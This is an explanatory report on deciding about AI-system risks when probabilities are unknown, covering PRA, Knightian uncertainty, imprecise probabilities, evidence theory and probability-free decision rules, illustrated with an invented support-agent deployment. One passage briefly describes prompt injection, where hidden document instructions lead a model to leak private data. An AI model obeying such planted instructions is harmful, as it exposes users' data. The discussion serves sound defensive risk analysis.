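# Managing the risks of AI systems when the probabilities of outcomes are unknown

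## What risk methods assume about probabilities and outcomes

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong with an activity, judging how likely and how harmful each possibility is, and deciding what to do about it. Nuclear engineers, insurers and drug regulators do much of this with probabilities. People who build or buy AI systems would like to do the same, but they often have no record for estimating how often a given failure happens, and they cannot be sure they have thought of every failure that matters. Specialists disagree about what to do then. Some defend and others depart from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts list accident scenarios, estimate the frequency and harm of each, and combine the results into a total.

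*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The answers form a table in which each row lists one scenario with its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of rows.

### The ordinary calculation

Analysts often condense such a table into one figure. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, write the usual formula as

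R = Σ fᵢ × cᵢ

where the sum runs over every adverse event i on the list, fᵢ is the number of times a year the event happens, and cᵢ is the harm it does each time. If the harm is in money, the total comes out in money per year.

Take a translation firm that runs an AI translator and has listed three things that can go wrong. The figures are invented.

| Event | Times a year | Cost each time | Cost per year |
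|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a bad translation | 200 | $50 | $10,000 |
| Confidential document sent to the wrong client | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Theft of the whole archive | 0.1 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | | | $150,000 |

The theft happens once in ten years on average but makes up two thirds of the total. A safeguard (any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe) that halved its frequency would save $50,000 in an average year, so the firm should be willing to pay up to that much a year for it. PRA works best in cases like this. Gutfraind and Bier grant that once analysts know the largest contributors to the risk, the decision may be straightforward, especially if cheap safeguards exist.

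Kaplan and Garrick disliked the single figure. A million-dollar theft every ten years and a hundred-dollar mistake a thousand times a year both average $100,000 a year, yet the mistakes are a running cost and the theft might close the firm. They preferred a curve showing the chance of a loss at least as large as each given size. A version of it for the translation firm would show losses of $50 or more 202.1 times a year, of $20,000 or more 2.1 times, and of $1,000,000 or more 0.1 times. The curve distinguishes rare large losses from frequent small ones, but it needs the same inputs as the single figure, so it also assumes that analysts can list the events and estimate their frequencies.

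The frequency of theft matters most in the example and has the least evidence behind it. One year without a theft tells a firm almost nothing about whether to expect one every ten years or one every thousand. Using the lower frequency reduces the total from $150,000 to $51,000 and the value of the safeguard from $50,000 a year to $500.

A gap in the list causes a different kind of error, because the sum counts any missing scenario as harmless. Critics made this complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear accidents. They argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the scenarios to fear are the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and gave two replies. First, the alternatives to building reactors also have unlisted consequences, so incompleteness alone cannot settle the choice. Second, analysts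 can add a row called "other" and estimate its probability as they would for any row, starting from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. The first reply is sound but limited, because one option may well have more or worse unlisted consequences than another. The second is weaker, because the row also needs an estimate of harm, and the fact that no such scenario has happened yet is no guide to how bad one would be.

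### Risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense

The economist Frank Knight drew the best-known distinction between measurable and unmeasurable chances in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He started from three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the odds for a perfect die without throwing it. A fire insurer can't calculate the odds of a fire, but can count how many similar buildings burned in the past. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory can neither calculate the odds nor find enough similar cases to count, and so makes an estimate and then estimates how far to trust it.

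Knight used "risk" only for situations in which people know the distribution of outcomes, by calculation or from statistics, and called the rest "uncertainty". (Elsewhere in this report, "risk" has its ordinary, broader meaning.) In practice, the difference is whether similar cases can be grouped. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost and pass it on to their customers. An insurer covering many houses can treat fire losses the same way, though the owner of a single house cannot. Nobody can pool a manufacturer's business decision with thousands of others like it, and Knight attributed business profit to this kind of uncertainty.

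He did not think the line was sharp. He pointed out that nothing is wholly unique, and that anyone who accepts a loose enough resemblance can assemble a class of "similar" cases. The difficulty is judging whether the cases are alike enough for their average to be meaningful.

Kaplan and Garrick drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. A probability of 0.632, for example, is the confidence a person has of drawing number 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. The same scale applies to an event that can happen only once. Probabilities in this sense are meant for cases where data are scarce, so scarcity is no reason to avoid them. Knight thought people produced such numbers all the time, but he denied that the numbers had the same standing as a measured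 frequency. Much of the later argument about AI is over whether that difference in standing should change what anyone does.

### Three situations that AI developers face

The probabilities of some AI risks can be estimated from data. A company that uses a classifier to sort routine mail can have staff check a large random sample to find out what share the classifier misfiles. As long as next month's mail resembles last month's, the company knows the probability of an error well enough to budget for it.

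In a second situation, the list of possible outcomes is complete enough, but their probabilities are unknown because there are no reliable frequencies to estimate them from. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a document so that a language model follows them and sends private data to a stranger. An analyst can describe this event, enter it in the table and estimate its cost. But how often it will happen next year depends on how many people try, and on what they try after the company blocks their first method. An opponent who changes methods in response to safeguards is called an adaptive adversary, and against one, last year's count of attacks is a poor basis for estimating next year's.

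In the remaining situation, outcomes are open-ended, meaning that the list of them is incomplete and no one can give a probability to the harms it omits. Knight mentioned such outcomes only in passing, as occurrences so unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgement. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) puts them at the centre of the problem for the most capable AI systems, which it contrasts with new medicines. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will injure the liver, but doctors know what liver injury looks like, what it costs and which tests reveal it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems behind that knowledge. AI has not had that time, and users may apply a general-purpose system in unforeseen ways that cause unforeseen harms.

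The claim is hard to test, because nobody can give an example of an unlisted harm in advance. After a harm occurs, someone can usually say that it fell under a listed heading such as "misuse". A heading that broad is little help to an analyst who has to estimate how often such harms will occur and how severe they will be.

Writers use the labels for uncertainty loosely. Gutfraind and Bier apply "Knightian or radical uncertainty" both to events that nobody can enumerate and to events whose probabilities are hard to determine. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) lists "unknown unknowns" and "black swans" among other names with broadly the same meaning. Carpenter and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of event, which is useful because a method that doesn't need an event's probability may still need the event to be identified.

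Planners in fields such as climate and infrastructure use a wider term, deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a condition where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of how a system works, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. A company's lawyers and sales staff, for example, might accept the same forecast of data leaks and still face deep uncertainty because they disagree about how to weigh a leak against faster service. Researchers commonly credit the idea to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 book by Lempert, Popper and Bankes. *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, describes a level of deep uncertainty where analysts can list several plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood, which closely matches the case of unknown probabilities.

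### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage showed how a person with consistent preferences will act as if every possibility had a probability, even where no frequencies exist. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) sets out exactly what a complete list involves, using the example of an omelette. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. These three acts and two states of the world, a good egg or a rotten one, give six consequences, from a six-egg omelette to five good eggs ruined. The only drawback of using the saucer is having to wash it.

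Savage defines a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, the states can be split into four, according to whether the egg is good or rotten and whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette. The cook can split states this way for any doubt that can be put into words, but not for one that has not occurred to anyone.

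Taken to its limit, Savage's theory would require a person to examine every policy for the rest of life against every possible state of the world and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could plan a picnic or play chess that way. So he meant people to apply the theory within a "small world", a problem cut down until they can look at everything in advance. He had no rule for how to cut a problem down and believed that this might always depend on judgement and experience.

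Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that economists have forgotten that Bayesian decision theory was meant only for small worlds. In a small world, the decision-maker has already thought through every piece of news that might arrive, and only has to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising them on new evidence. In a large world, an event can have implications that no one had explored, and a sensible person may then redraw the list of states and rethink the probabilities from the start. Binmore would keep the theory, which he considers as good a modelling tool as any available, but he objects to the claim that it is the only rational way to decide in every situation.

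### Systems built on language models

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that produces text in response to text. An LLM-based system is a product that combines the model with data sources, tools, permissions, filters on inputs and outputs, and the people who operate it. In one common design, the system first looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model with the user's question. Gutfraind and Bier suggest using several different filters in series and defaulting to human intervention when something looks wrong.

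To treat an AI system that takes text as a small world, a designer would have to list its possible inputs. Savage's example of a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, has 4,096 states. A message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible forms, not counting earlier messages or documents the system might look up. Most of those forms are gibberish, and their number alone would not rule out this approach. A thermometer also has endless possible readings, but engineers can group them into bands because nearby temperatures have similar effects. Designers have no comparable assurance that messages which look alike to a person will get similar replies.

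Uses are as hard to list as inputs. Shevlane and co-authors, quoted by Carpenter and colleagues, argue that no one can fully anticipate before deployment how a model will interact with a complex environment, since users may find new applications for it or new ways of wording their requests. The system's actions are easier to list. A system without access to the payment software cannot make a payment, whatever someone types, and a designer can often write down every action the permissions allow. The list of harms that those actions might cause in unforeseen circumstances is longer.

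We can compare different methods by applying them to the same invented case. A company is considering an LLM-based customer support agent that can read accounts, issue refunds and change orders. It has three options: let the agent act with full autonomy (A), require a member of staff to approve consequential actions (B), or not deploy it (C). The coming year may bring benign use, odd inputs that the designers did not plan for, or an attack. The table gives made-up payoffs to the company for the year, in arbitrary units of money.

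| Option | Benign use | Odd inputs | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full autonomy | 100 | 20 | −500 |
| B: human approval of consequential actions | 60 | 40 | −50 |
| C: no deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approval takes staff time, so B earns less than A when nothing goes wrong, but B limits the loss when someone attacks. The zeros for C are a simplification, because a company without the agent also runs risks, as Kaplan and Garrick's reply to their critics would suggest.

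If the company has probabilities for the three columns, it can multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results, as in the translation example but with gains included. Suppose that odd inputs have a probability of 10%. Then A has the highest average payoff if the probability of an attack is below about 7%, B has it from there to about 53%, and C has it above that. The company does not need a precise figure, but it does need to know whether the probability of an attack is above or below 7%. If thousands of firms had run similar agents for years, it could look this up. If it is among the first, it can list the three columns but has no probabilities for them. An open-ended outcome would be a fourth column that no one has thought of, where the payoffs of A and B could be anything.

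### Five positions

Specialists who face a table like this one without agreed probabilities give five kinds of advice.

- Estimate the probabilities anyway, from whatever data, models and structured expert judgement are available, and decide by the result.
- Replace each single probability with a range, and carry the range through to the decision.
- Choose by a rule that uses no probabilities, for instance by comparing the worst outcome of each option.
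- Prove a statistical limit on the rate of errors that holds for any distribution of the data, on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that test cases and future cases could change places without altering their joint distribution.
- Search for hazards, the states of a system that can lead to harm, and design protection against them without numbers, drawing on collections such as the Risk-reducing Design and Operations Toolkit (RDOT), in which Gutfraind catalogued more than 100 strategies that recur across different fields.

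## The case for ranges of probability instead of single numbers

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are each black or yellow, in an undisclosed proportion. A player can win $100 by betting on the colour of the next ball drawn. Many people choose to bet on red rather than black, but many of the same people choose to bet on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow".

Each choice looks sensible, but no single assignment of probabilities fits both. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, someone who prefers red to black must think r is larger than b. Someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" must think b + y is larger than r + y, and therefore that b is larger than r. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) used cases like this to argue against Savage's view that a consistent person acts as if every possibility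 had a probability. He said that many reasonable people do not want to obey Savage's postulates here, and that their choices are deliberate and follow a simple rule.

The players favour two of the bets because they know the chances of winning, which are one third and two thirds. The chance of winning on black could be anything from zero to two thirds, and on "red or yellow" anything from one third to one.

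Defenders of probability ranges think the evidence on many real questions resembles the evidence about the black balls. Elga explains their motive well in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), though he rejects their conclusion. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is about 83%. But suppose a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. There seems to be no good reason to put the probability that toothpaste comes next at 54% rather than 18% or 91%. A defender of ranges would give an interval, such as 10% to 80%, and say that a faster computer could not narrow it because the evidence is too unspecific. When a company guesses how often attackers will target a new kind of product, its evidence is more like the evidence about the bag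 than the evidence about the coin.

### Choosing with a set of probabilities

An imprecise probability is a set of probability distributions that takes the place of a single one. Call the set M. Each distribution P in M gives an option f its own expected value, E_P(f), and the lowest and highest of these are the option's lower and upper expectation:

lower expectation of f = minimum of E_P(f) over all P in M

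upper expectation of f = maximum of E_P(f) over all P in M

For a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, the two figures are the lower and upper probability of the event. For black, these are 0 and 2/3. In lecture slides, the mathematician Gert de Cooman calls M a credal set if it is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own limits and every mixture of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* lists statistics, psychology, linguistics and behavioural economics among the fields that use models of this kind.

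A decision-maker with a set of distributions still needs a rule for choosing between options. The best-known rule is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. Someone following it chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. In Ellsberg's first choice, the lower expectations are $33.33 for red and $0 for black. In the second, they are $33.33 for "red or yellow" and $66.67 for "black or yellow". A player who follows the rule therefore makes both of the common choices.

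Now take the company with the support agent, and suppose that it can say only that the probability of an attack next year lies between 1% and 30%. The earlier calculation held odd inputs at a fixed 10%. Here it is more convenient to assume that if no attack comes, the year brings odd inputs one time in five and benign use otherwise. Without an attack, full autonomy (A) is then worth 84 on average and human approval (B) is worth 56. If a is the probability of an attack, the expected values are

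A: 84 − 584a

B: 56 − 106a

C: 0

Both formulas fall in a straight line as a rises, so the lowest value in each case is at the top of the range.

| Option | Expected value if attack is at 1% | Expected value if attack is at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A: full autonomy | 78.2 | −91.2 |
| B: human approval | 54.9 | 24.2 |
| C: no deployment | 0 | 0 |

The rule selects B. Option A is best for any probability of attack below about 5.9%, and part of the range lies below that figure. Option C is never the best, because B stays above zero until the probability of an attack reaches about 53%. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose rule Elga describes, would first keep every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set and then apply further tests that depend on the person's values. The first step removes C and leaves the company to choose between A and B.

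So the range is enough to decide whether to deploy the agent, but not how cautiously. The company loses about 23 units by choosing B if attacks turn out to be as rare as 1%, and about 115 by choosing A if they turn out to be as common as 30%.

### Belief and plausibility

Another approach, called Dempster-Shafer theory or evidence theory, is to measure how much of the evidence supports an outcome and how much rules it out. Lohn (2026) recommends it to policymakers in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington. He explains it with a six-sided die that has only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank.

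One of the six sides certainly has a star, so the *belief* in a star is 1/6. Two sides certainly do not, so the *plausibility* of a star, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, is 4/6. The gap between the two values comes from the three hidden sides. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that answer assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

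In general, the analyst spreads a total weight of 1 over *sets* of outcomes. For the die, the weights are 1/6 on {star}, 2/6 on {blank} and 3/6 on {star, blank}, where the last is the weight of evidence that does not distinguish between the two. The belief in an outcome is the sum of the weights on sets that contain only that outcome, and its plausibility is the sum of the weights on all sets that include it. A single probability cannot represent weight that is not divided between outcomes. In one of Lohn's examples, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, so the jury's belief in his guilt is 0.8. The other 0.2 is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

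Lohn applies this to estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In one study, a group of sceptics put the probability of human extinction or a comparable disaster at 0.001, and a group of concerned experts put it at 0.25. Lohn proposes asking each expert for three numbers that add up to 1: confidence that the catastrophe will happen, confidence that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 0.25 might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] if they think the question is well understood, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if they know almost nothing about it. The plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. The two groups could even agree on the evidence *for* catastrophe and differ only on the evidence against it and on how much they don't know. For example, the sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998].

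These conversions divide the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out. The answer of 1/3 for the die relies on the same assumption. Here it produces a probability of 0.25, which looks firm even though it is based on only 0.004 of evidence. An expert who was 99.6% ignorant might well decline to give a probability. The examples show that very different states of knowledge could lie behind one figure, but nobody asked the experts in the study which state was theirs.

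Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both multiply the experts' weights together, but Dempster's rule discards any part where the experts contradict each other and scales up the rest, while Yager's counts that part as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling, which resembles an average, is for experts who have read the same evidence. The result depends on the rule and on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

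| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Confidence that no catastrophe will happen | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Confidence that no catastrophe will happen | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, from experts rated 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same, from experts rated 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
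| The same, from experts rated 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Two similar-sounding statements can therefore yield a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure. This makes sense if each has independent evidence that there will be no catastrophe, but it is absurd if both read the same articles. Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming and warns that when experts conflict, belief and plausibility may no longer be lower and upper limits on a probability. He also accepts that experts may be worse at judging belief than at judging probability, which they have practised more.

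His practical advice still holds despite these difficulties, because it doesn't depend on the combination rules. Officials who ask an expert how likely a catastrophe is should also ask how strong the evidence for it is and how strong the evidence against it is.

### Ranges for quantities

The methods so far concern events that either happen or don't. For a quantity such as the cost of a data leak, analysts can use a probability box, or p-box, which is a pair of curves that enclose every distribution they consider possible. Suppose a company thinks a leak has a 40% to 80% chance of costing at most $100,000, an 85% to 99% chance of costing at most $1 million, and no chance of costing more than $5 million. The average cost of a leak then lies between $29,000 and $1.24 million. That range is wide, but the probability that a leak costs more than $1 million is at most 15%, which may be all an insurer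 needs to know. A p-box turns Kaplan and Garrick's curve of losses into a band, which is wider where the probabilities are less certain.

### Which representation for which evidence

Risk analysts sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness that more knowledge would not remove, like the fall of a die. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, like not knowing what is on the die's hidden sides. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, reviewed methods from a pool of about 370 publications and based their advice largely on this division. They recommend ordinary probabilities when randomness dominates and the data are good enough to estimate distributions. When lack of knowledge dominates, they recommend evidence theory or fuzzy logic, which gives degrees of membership in verbal categories such as "moderately likely". When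 data are sparse, they recommend starting by drawing out experts' reasoning in a structured way. When both kinds of uncertainty matter, they recommend combining methods, and give the example of a hospital's power supply, where engineers have failure statistics for the components but know much less about how the backup systems would behave together.

Following that advice, the company with the support agent could estimate the share of odd inputs from trial logs and use an ordinary probability for it, while keeping a range for attacks. The review leaves imprecise probabilities and p-boxes out of its comparison because they are less common in everyday risk management. Kutej and Rass also say that nobody has validated their selection procedure, and that studies applying several methods to the same problem are rare. The case for matching methods to evidence therefore rests on what each method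 can express, with little proof that matching leads to better decisions. Kutej and Rass treat ignorance, in which analysts cannot give even a plausible range, as a separate condition. Open-ended outcomes belong there, because adjusting the limits of a range cannot account for an outcome that is missing from the table.

A range also doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) suggest reporting an interval together with a rating of the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. The interval might be a 25% to 50% chance that a model gives inaccurate information, which readers can compare with the chances of two heads in two coin tosses and one head in one toss. A manager can use the rating to decide whether to act or to collect more data first. A careful assessment of poor data still gets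 a "weak", because the rating does not grade the assessor's work. Current practice falls well short of this. Wilson and colleagues surveyed fairness evaluations of hiring tools and found that evaluators reported results without any measure of variability 75% of the time.

### Where the limits come from

If a company cannot justify a probability of 12%, it may not be able to justify limits of 1% and 30% either. In *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) object that intervals are as subjective as the probabilities they replace, and that decisions based on them can be extremely sensitive to the exact limits. They add that giving up probabilities means losing the well-developed mathematics for combining them.

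The support-agent example supports the sensitivity objection only near certain values of the upper limit. Under the maxmin rule, the company picks A if the upper limit is below 5.9%, B if it is between 5.9% and 53%, and C if it is higher. The company doesn't have to defend 30% in particular, since 15% or 45% would lead to the same choice. But if an attack under B cost 200 units instead of 50, the company would deploy the agent with an upper limit of 21% and refuse to with one of 23%, and hardly anyone could justify choosing one of those limits over the other. The company should therefore calculate the values at which its choice changes before it argues about the limits.

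Under the maxmin rule, the lower limit does not affect the company's choice. A range of 1% to 30% leads to the same decision as a range of 29% to 30%, even though only the first allows for attacks being very rare. Levi's rule avoids this drawback by keeping A under consideration. An analyst who widened the set to include every possible distribution would be using maximin, which uses no probabilities, and would choose C.

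### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person never has a range of probabilities. Suppose someone's probability of rain tomorrow is the interval from 10% to 80%. They care only about money, and they know in advance that they will be offered two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

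A person with a single probability always takes at least one of the two bets, since the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. But with the range, the lowest expected value is −$5 for the first bet and −$7.50 for the second. Someone who judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value turns both down, and so gives up the $5 they would be certain to gain by taking both. Levi's rule also permits turning both down.

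Defenders of ranges could say that the person should bet as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range. Elga answers that evidence too vague to justify an exact probability is also too vague to justify an exact price for a bet. Defenders could instead say that refusing the first bet narrows the range to between 60% and 80%, which makes the second bet attractive. Elga replies that, by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would have to make someone more confident of rain, even though they had learned nothing about the weather. Or defenders could say that anyone who refuses the first bet must plan to take the second. Elga objects that the second bet has the same payoffs whether or not the first was offered, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently in the two cases.

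The argument depends on the premise that refusing both bets is irrational. Levi denied this premise, and Elga admits that his only support for it is asking readers to picture the case. His conclusion would also be of little help to a company with weak evidence, because he requires the company to have *some* exact probability but does not claim that the evidence settles which one.

Elga (2012) later withdrew part of his argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepting that it fails against a maxmin chooser who looks ahead. Such a person sees that if they take the first bet, they will also take the second, because that turns a possible loss into a sure $5. They also see that if they refuse the first, they will refuse the second and end with nothing. They therefore take both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply more broadly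 that Elga assumes too much about rationality and that people who use ranges of probability can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, also finds an acceptable rule that handles the two bets, but then builds a more elaborate puzzle that he considers harder to avoid.

A company should apply the rule to its decisions together. If it judges each project separately by its lowest value, it may reject two projects that would have offset each other's losses.

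### When learning widens a range

Elga notes that people who look ahead and follow the maxmin rule must sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. This happens because of dilation, in which a range of probabilities becomes wider whatever a person learns.

Suppose that exactly half of a support agent's draft replies are faulty and the company picks one at random, so the probability that the reply is sound is 50%. An automated grader then labels it "sound" or "faulty". Nobody has checked the grader's accuracy, which is the same for sound and faulty replies but could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the reply is sound is now between 40% and 90% if the label is "sound", and between 10% and 60% if the label is "faulty". Either label turns an exact probability of 50% into a range 50 percentage points wide.

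Suppose a sound reply earns the company $10 and a faulty one loses it $8. If the company doesn't see the label, sending the reply is worth $1 on average. If it sees either label, the lowest expected value of sending the reply is negative (−$0.80 after "sound" and −$6.20 after "faulty"), so it withholds the reply and earns nothing. A company that foresees this will pay up to $1 not to see the label.

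In a doctoral thesis on decisions under scientific uncertainty, Bradley defends sets of probabilities against the "so-called problem of dilation". The widening is defensible because the label ties a question with a known chance to a grader of unknown quality, so doubt about the grader becomes doubt about the answer. Paying to avoid information is harder to defend, but the company would do so only if it decided afresh after each label. If it chose a policy in advance, it would compare sending everything, worth $1 whatever q is, with sending only what the grader labels sound, worth 9q − 4 dollars, or between −$0.40 and $4.10. By the maxmin rule it would send everything, and it would have no reason to pay to avoid the labels. Elga would object that a plan gives a person who cares only about money no reason to stick to it. That is less of a problem for an organisation, which has written procedures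 and staff who answer for breaking them. The company could also test the grader on replies that people have already checked. If q turned out to be above about 56%, following the labels would be worth more than ignoring them.

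## The case for decision rules that use no probabilities

A company that uses a range of probabilities doesn't have to defend a single number, but it still has to defend the ends of the range. Some writers think even that is too much to expect on certain questions. The social theorist Jon Elster said that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anyone would act on it. Sunstein (2024) quotes Elster in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* and has the same doubt about a stated probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years.

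Rules that use no probabilities need only a table of payoffs, though the table must still list every state that matters.

### Four rules and one table

With full autonomy (A), the support agent's payoff is 100 under benign use, 20 under odd inputs and −500 under attack. With human approval (B), the corresponding payoffs are 60, 40 and −50. With no deployment (C), the payoff is 0 in all three cases.

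*Maximin* chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −500, −50 and 0, so it chooses C. The statistician Abraham Wald adapted the rule from John von Neumann's work on games. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that Wald treated uncertainty as a player, "Nature", and had the decision-maker assume that this player is hostile.

*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, defines an option's regret in each state as the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. In a benign year the best payoff is 100, so B has a regret of 40 and C has a regret of 100. With odd inputs the best is 40, from B, so B has no regret. In an attack the best is 0, from C, so A has a regret of 500 and B has a regret of 50. The rule selects B because its largest regret, 50, is the smallest of the three.

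*Equal weighting*, also known as the Laplace rule, treats the states as equally likely and picks the highest average. It also picks B.

In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in a short note whose history *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. *Hurwicz's rule* scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs, with a weight w between 0 and 1 on the best and 1 − w on the worst.

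| Option | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average payoff | Hurwicz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full autonomy | −500 | 500 | −127 | 600w − 500 |
| B: human approval | −50 | 50 | 17 | 110w − 50 |
| C: no deployment | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Hurwicz's rule picks C when w is below about 0.45, B when w is between about 0.45 and 0.92, and A when w is higher. A company can find its own w with a simpler choice. If it would be just as happy with a certain $40 as with a ticket that pays either $100 or nothing at unknown odds, its w is 0.4, and it should choose C and not deploy the agent. A company that valued the ticket at $50 would have a w of 0.5 and should choose B. Few managers could say with confidence whether their company values the ticket at $40 or $50.

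Each rule ignores something that a sensible person might care about. Maximin would still pick C if B lost 1 unit in an attack and earned a million in a benign year. Critics of maximin accept that this much caution makes sense against a real opponent, but point out that nature is not one. The support-agent case has real opponents in one column, but they want money, not specifically to maximise the company's loss, and they do not decide whether the year brings attackers. Hurwicz's rule ignores the payoffs of A and B for odd inputs, because these are neither the best nor the worst for either option.

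Letting the rules vote can fail badly, though the company might consider it because two of the rules agree on B and a third may do so. The next three plans, also invented, illustrate the problem.

| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 110 | −30 |
| Y | 42 | 48 | −10 |
| Z | −5 | 100 | −20 |

Equal weighting ranks the options X, Y, Z; maximin ranks them Y, Z, X; and Hurwicz's rule with w at 0.25 ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the rules rank X above Y, two rank Y above Z, and two rank Z above X, so the majority ranking is circular.

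### Milnor's conditions

A better way to choose among the rules might be to list the conditions any reasonable rule should meet and see which rule meets them. The mathematician John Milnor tried this with ten conditions in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum that he published in a book in 1954. All four rules meet six of the conditions but differ on the other four. The six are mostly modest. For example, the labels on the rows and columns should not matter, and an option that is better in every state should rank higher.

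| Condition | Rules that break it |
|---|---|
| A new option does not change the ranking of the old ones | Minimax regret |
| Adding the same amount to every payoff in one state does not change the ranking | Maximin, Hurwicz |
| Splitting a state into two identical ones does not change the ranking | Equal weighting |
| A coin toss between two equally good options is no worse than either | Hurwicz |

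Milnor proved that no rule can meet all ten conditions. This is because equal weighting is the only rule that orders all the options, ignores labels, ranks an option above another that does worse in every state, and meets the first two conditions in the table, but it breaks the third.

All of these failures can occur in small examples, most of them with the support agent. Suppose the company gets a fourth option, D, which is to not deploy the agent and to buy a contract that costs 200 and pays 300 if attackers strike such agents that year. Its payoffs are −200, −200 and +100. D raises the best payoff in an attack from 0 to 100, so every other option's regret in that column rises by 100. The largest regrets are now 600 for A, 150 for B, 100 for C and 300 for D. Adding D therefore changes the minimax regret choice from B to C, even though D is not chosen.

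The rule's recommendation would change even if the offer came from someone who knew nothing about attacks, so the change can't be defended as a response to information in the offer. The offer is still a good reason to think again about the attack, since an insurer who sells 300 of cover for 200 presumably thinks the chance of an attack is below two thirds.

Maximin's choice can change if an industry fund pays every company 60 in a year with attacks, whether or not it deployed an agent. B now yields 60, 40 and 10, and C yields 0, 0 and 60. Maximin therefore selects B instead of C, although the payment is the same whatever the company does. The switch is easier to defend here, because the payment may determine whether the company survives its worst year.

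The choice made by equal weighting depends on how finely the analyst divides the states. If the analyst splits "attack" into stolen refunds, leaked accounts and altered orders, with the same payoffs as before, the average for B falls to −10 and the rule picks C. If the analyst instead lists twelve kinds of benign use, the average for A rises to 51.4, just above the 50.7 for B, and the rule picks A, full autonomy. Sunstein rejects the rule as arbitrary because, by hypothesis, nobody has grounds to think the states equally likely.

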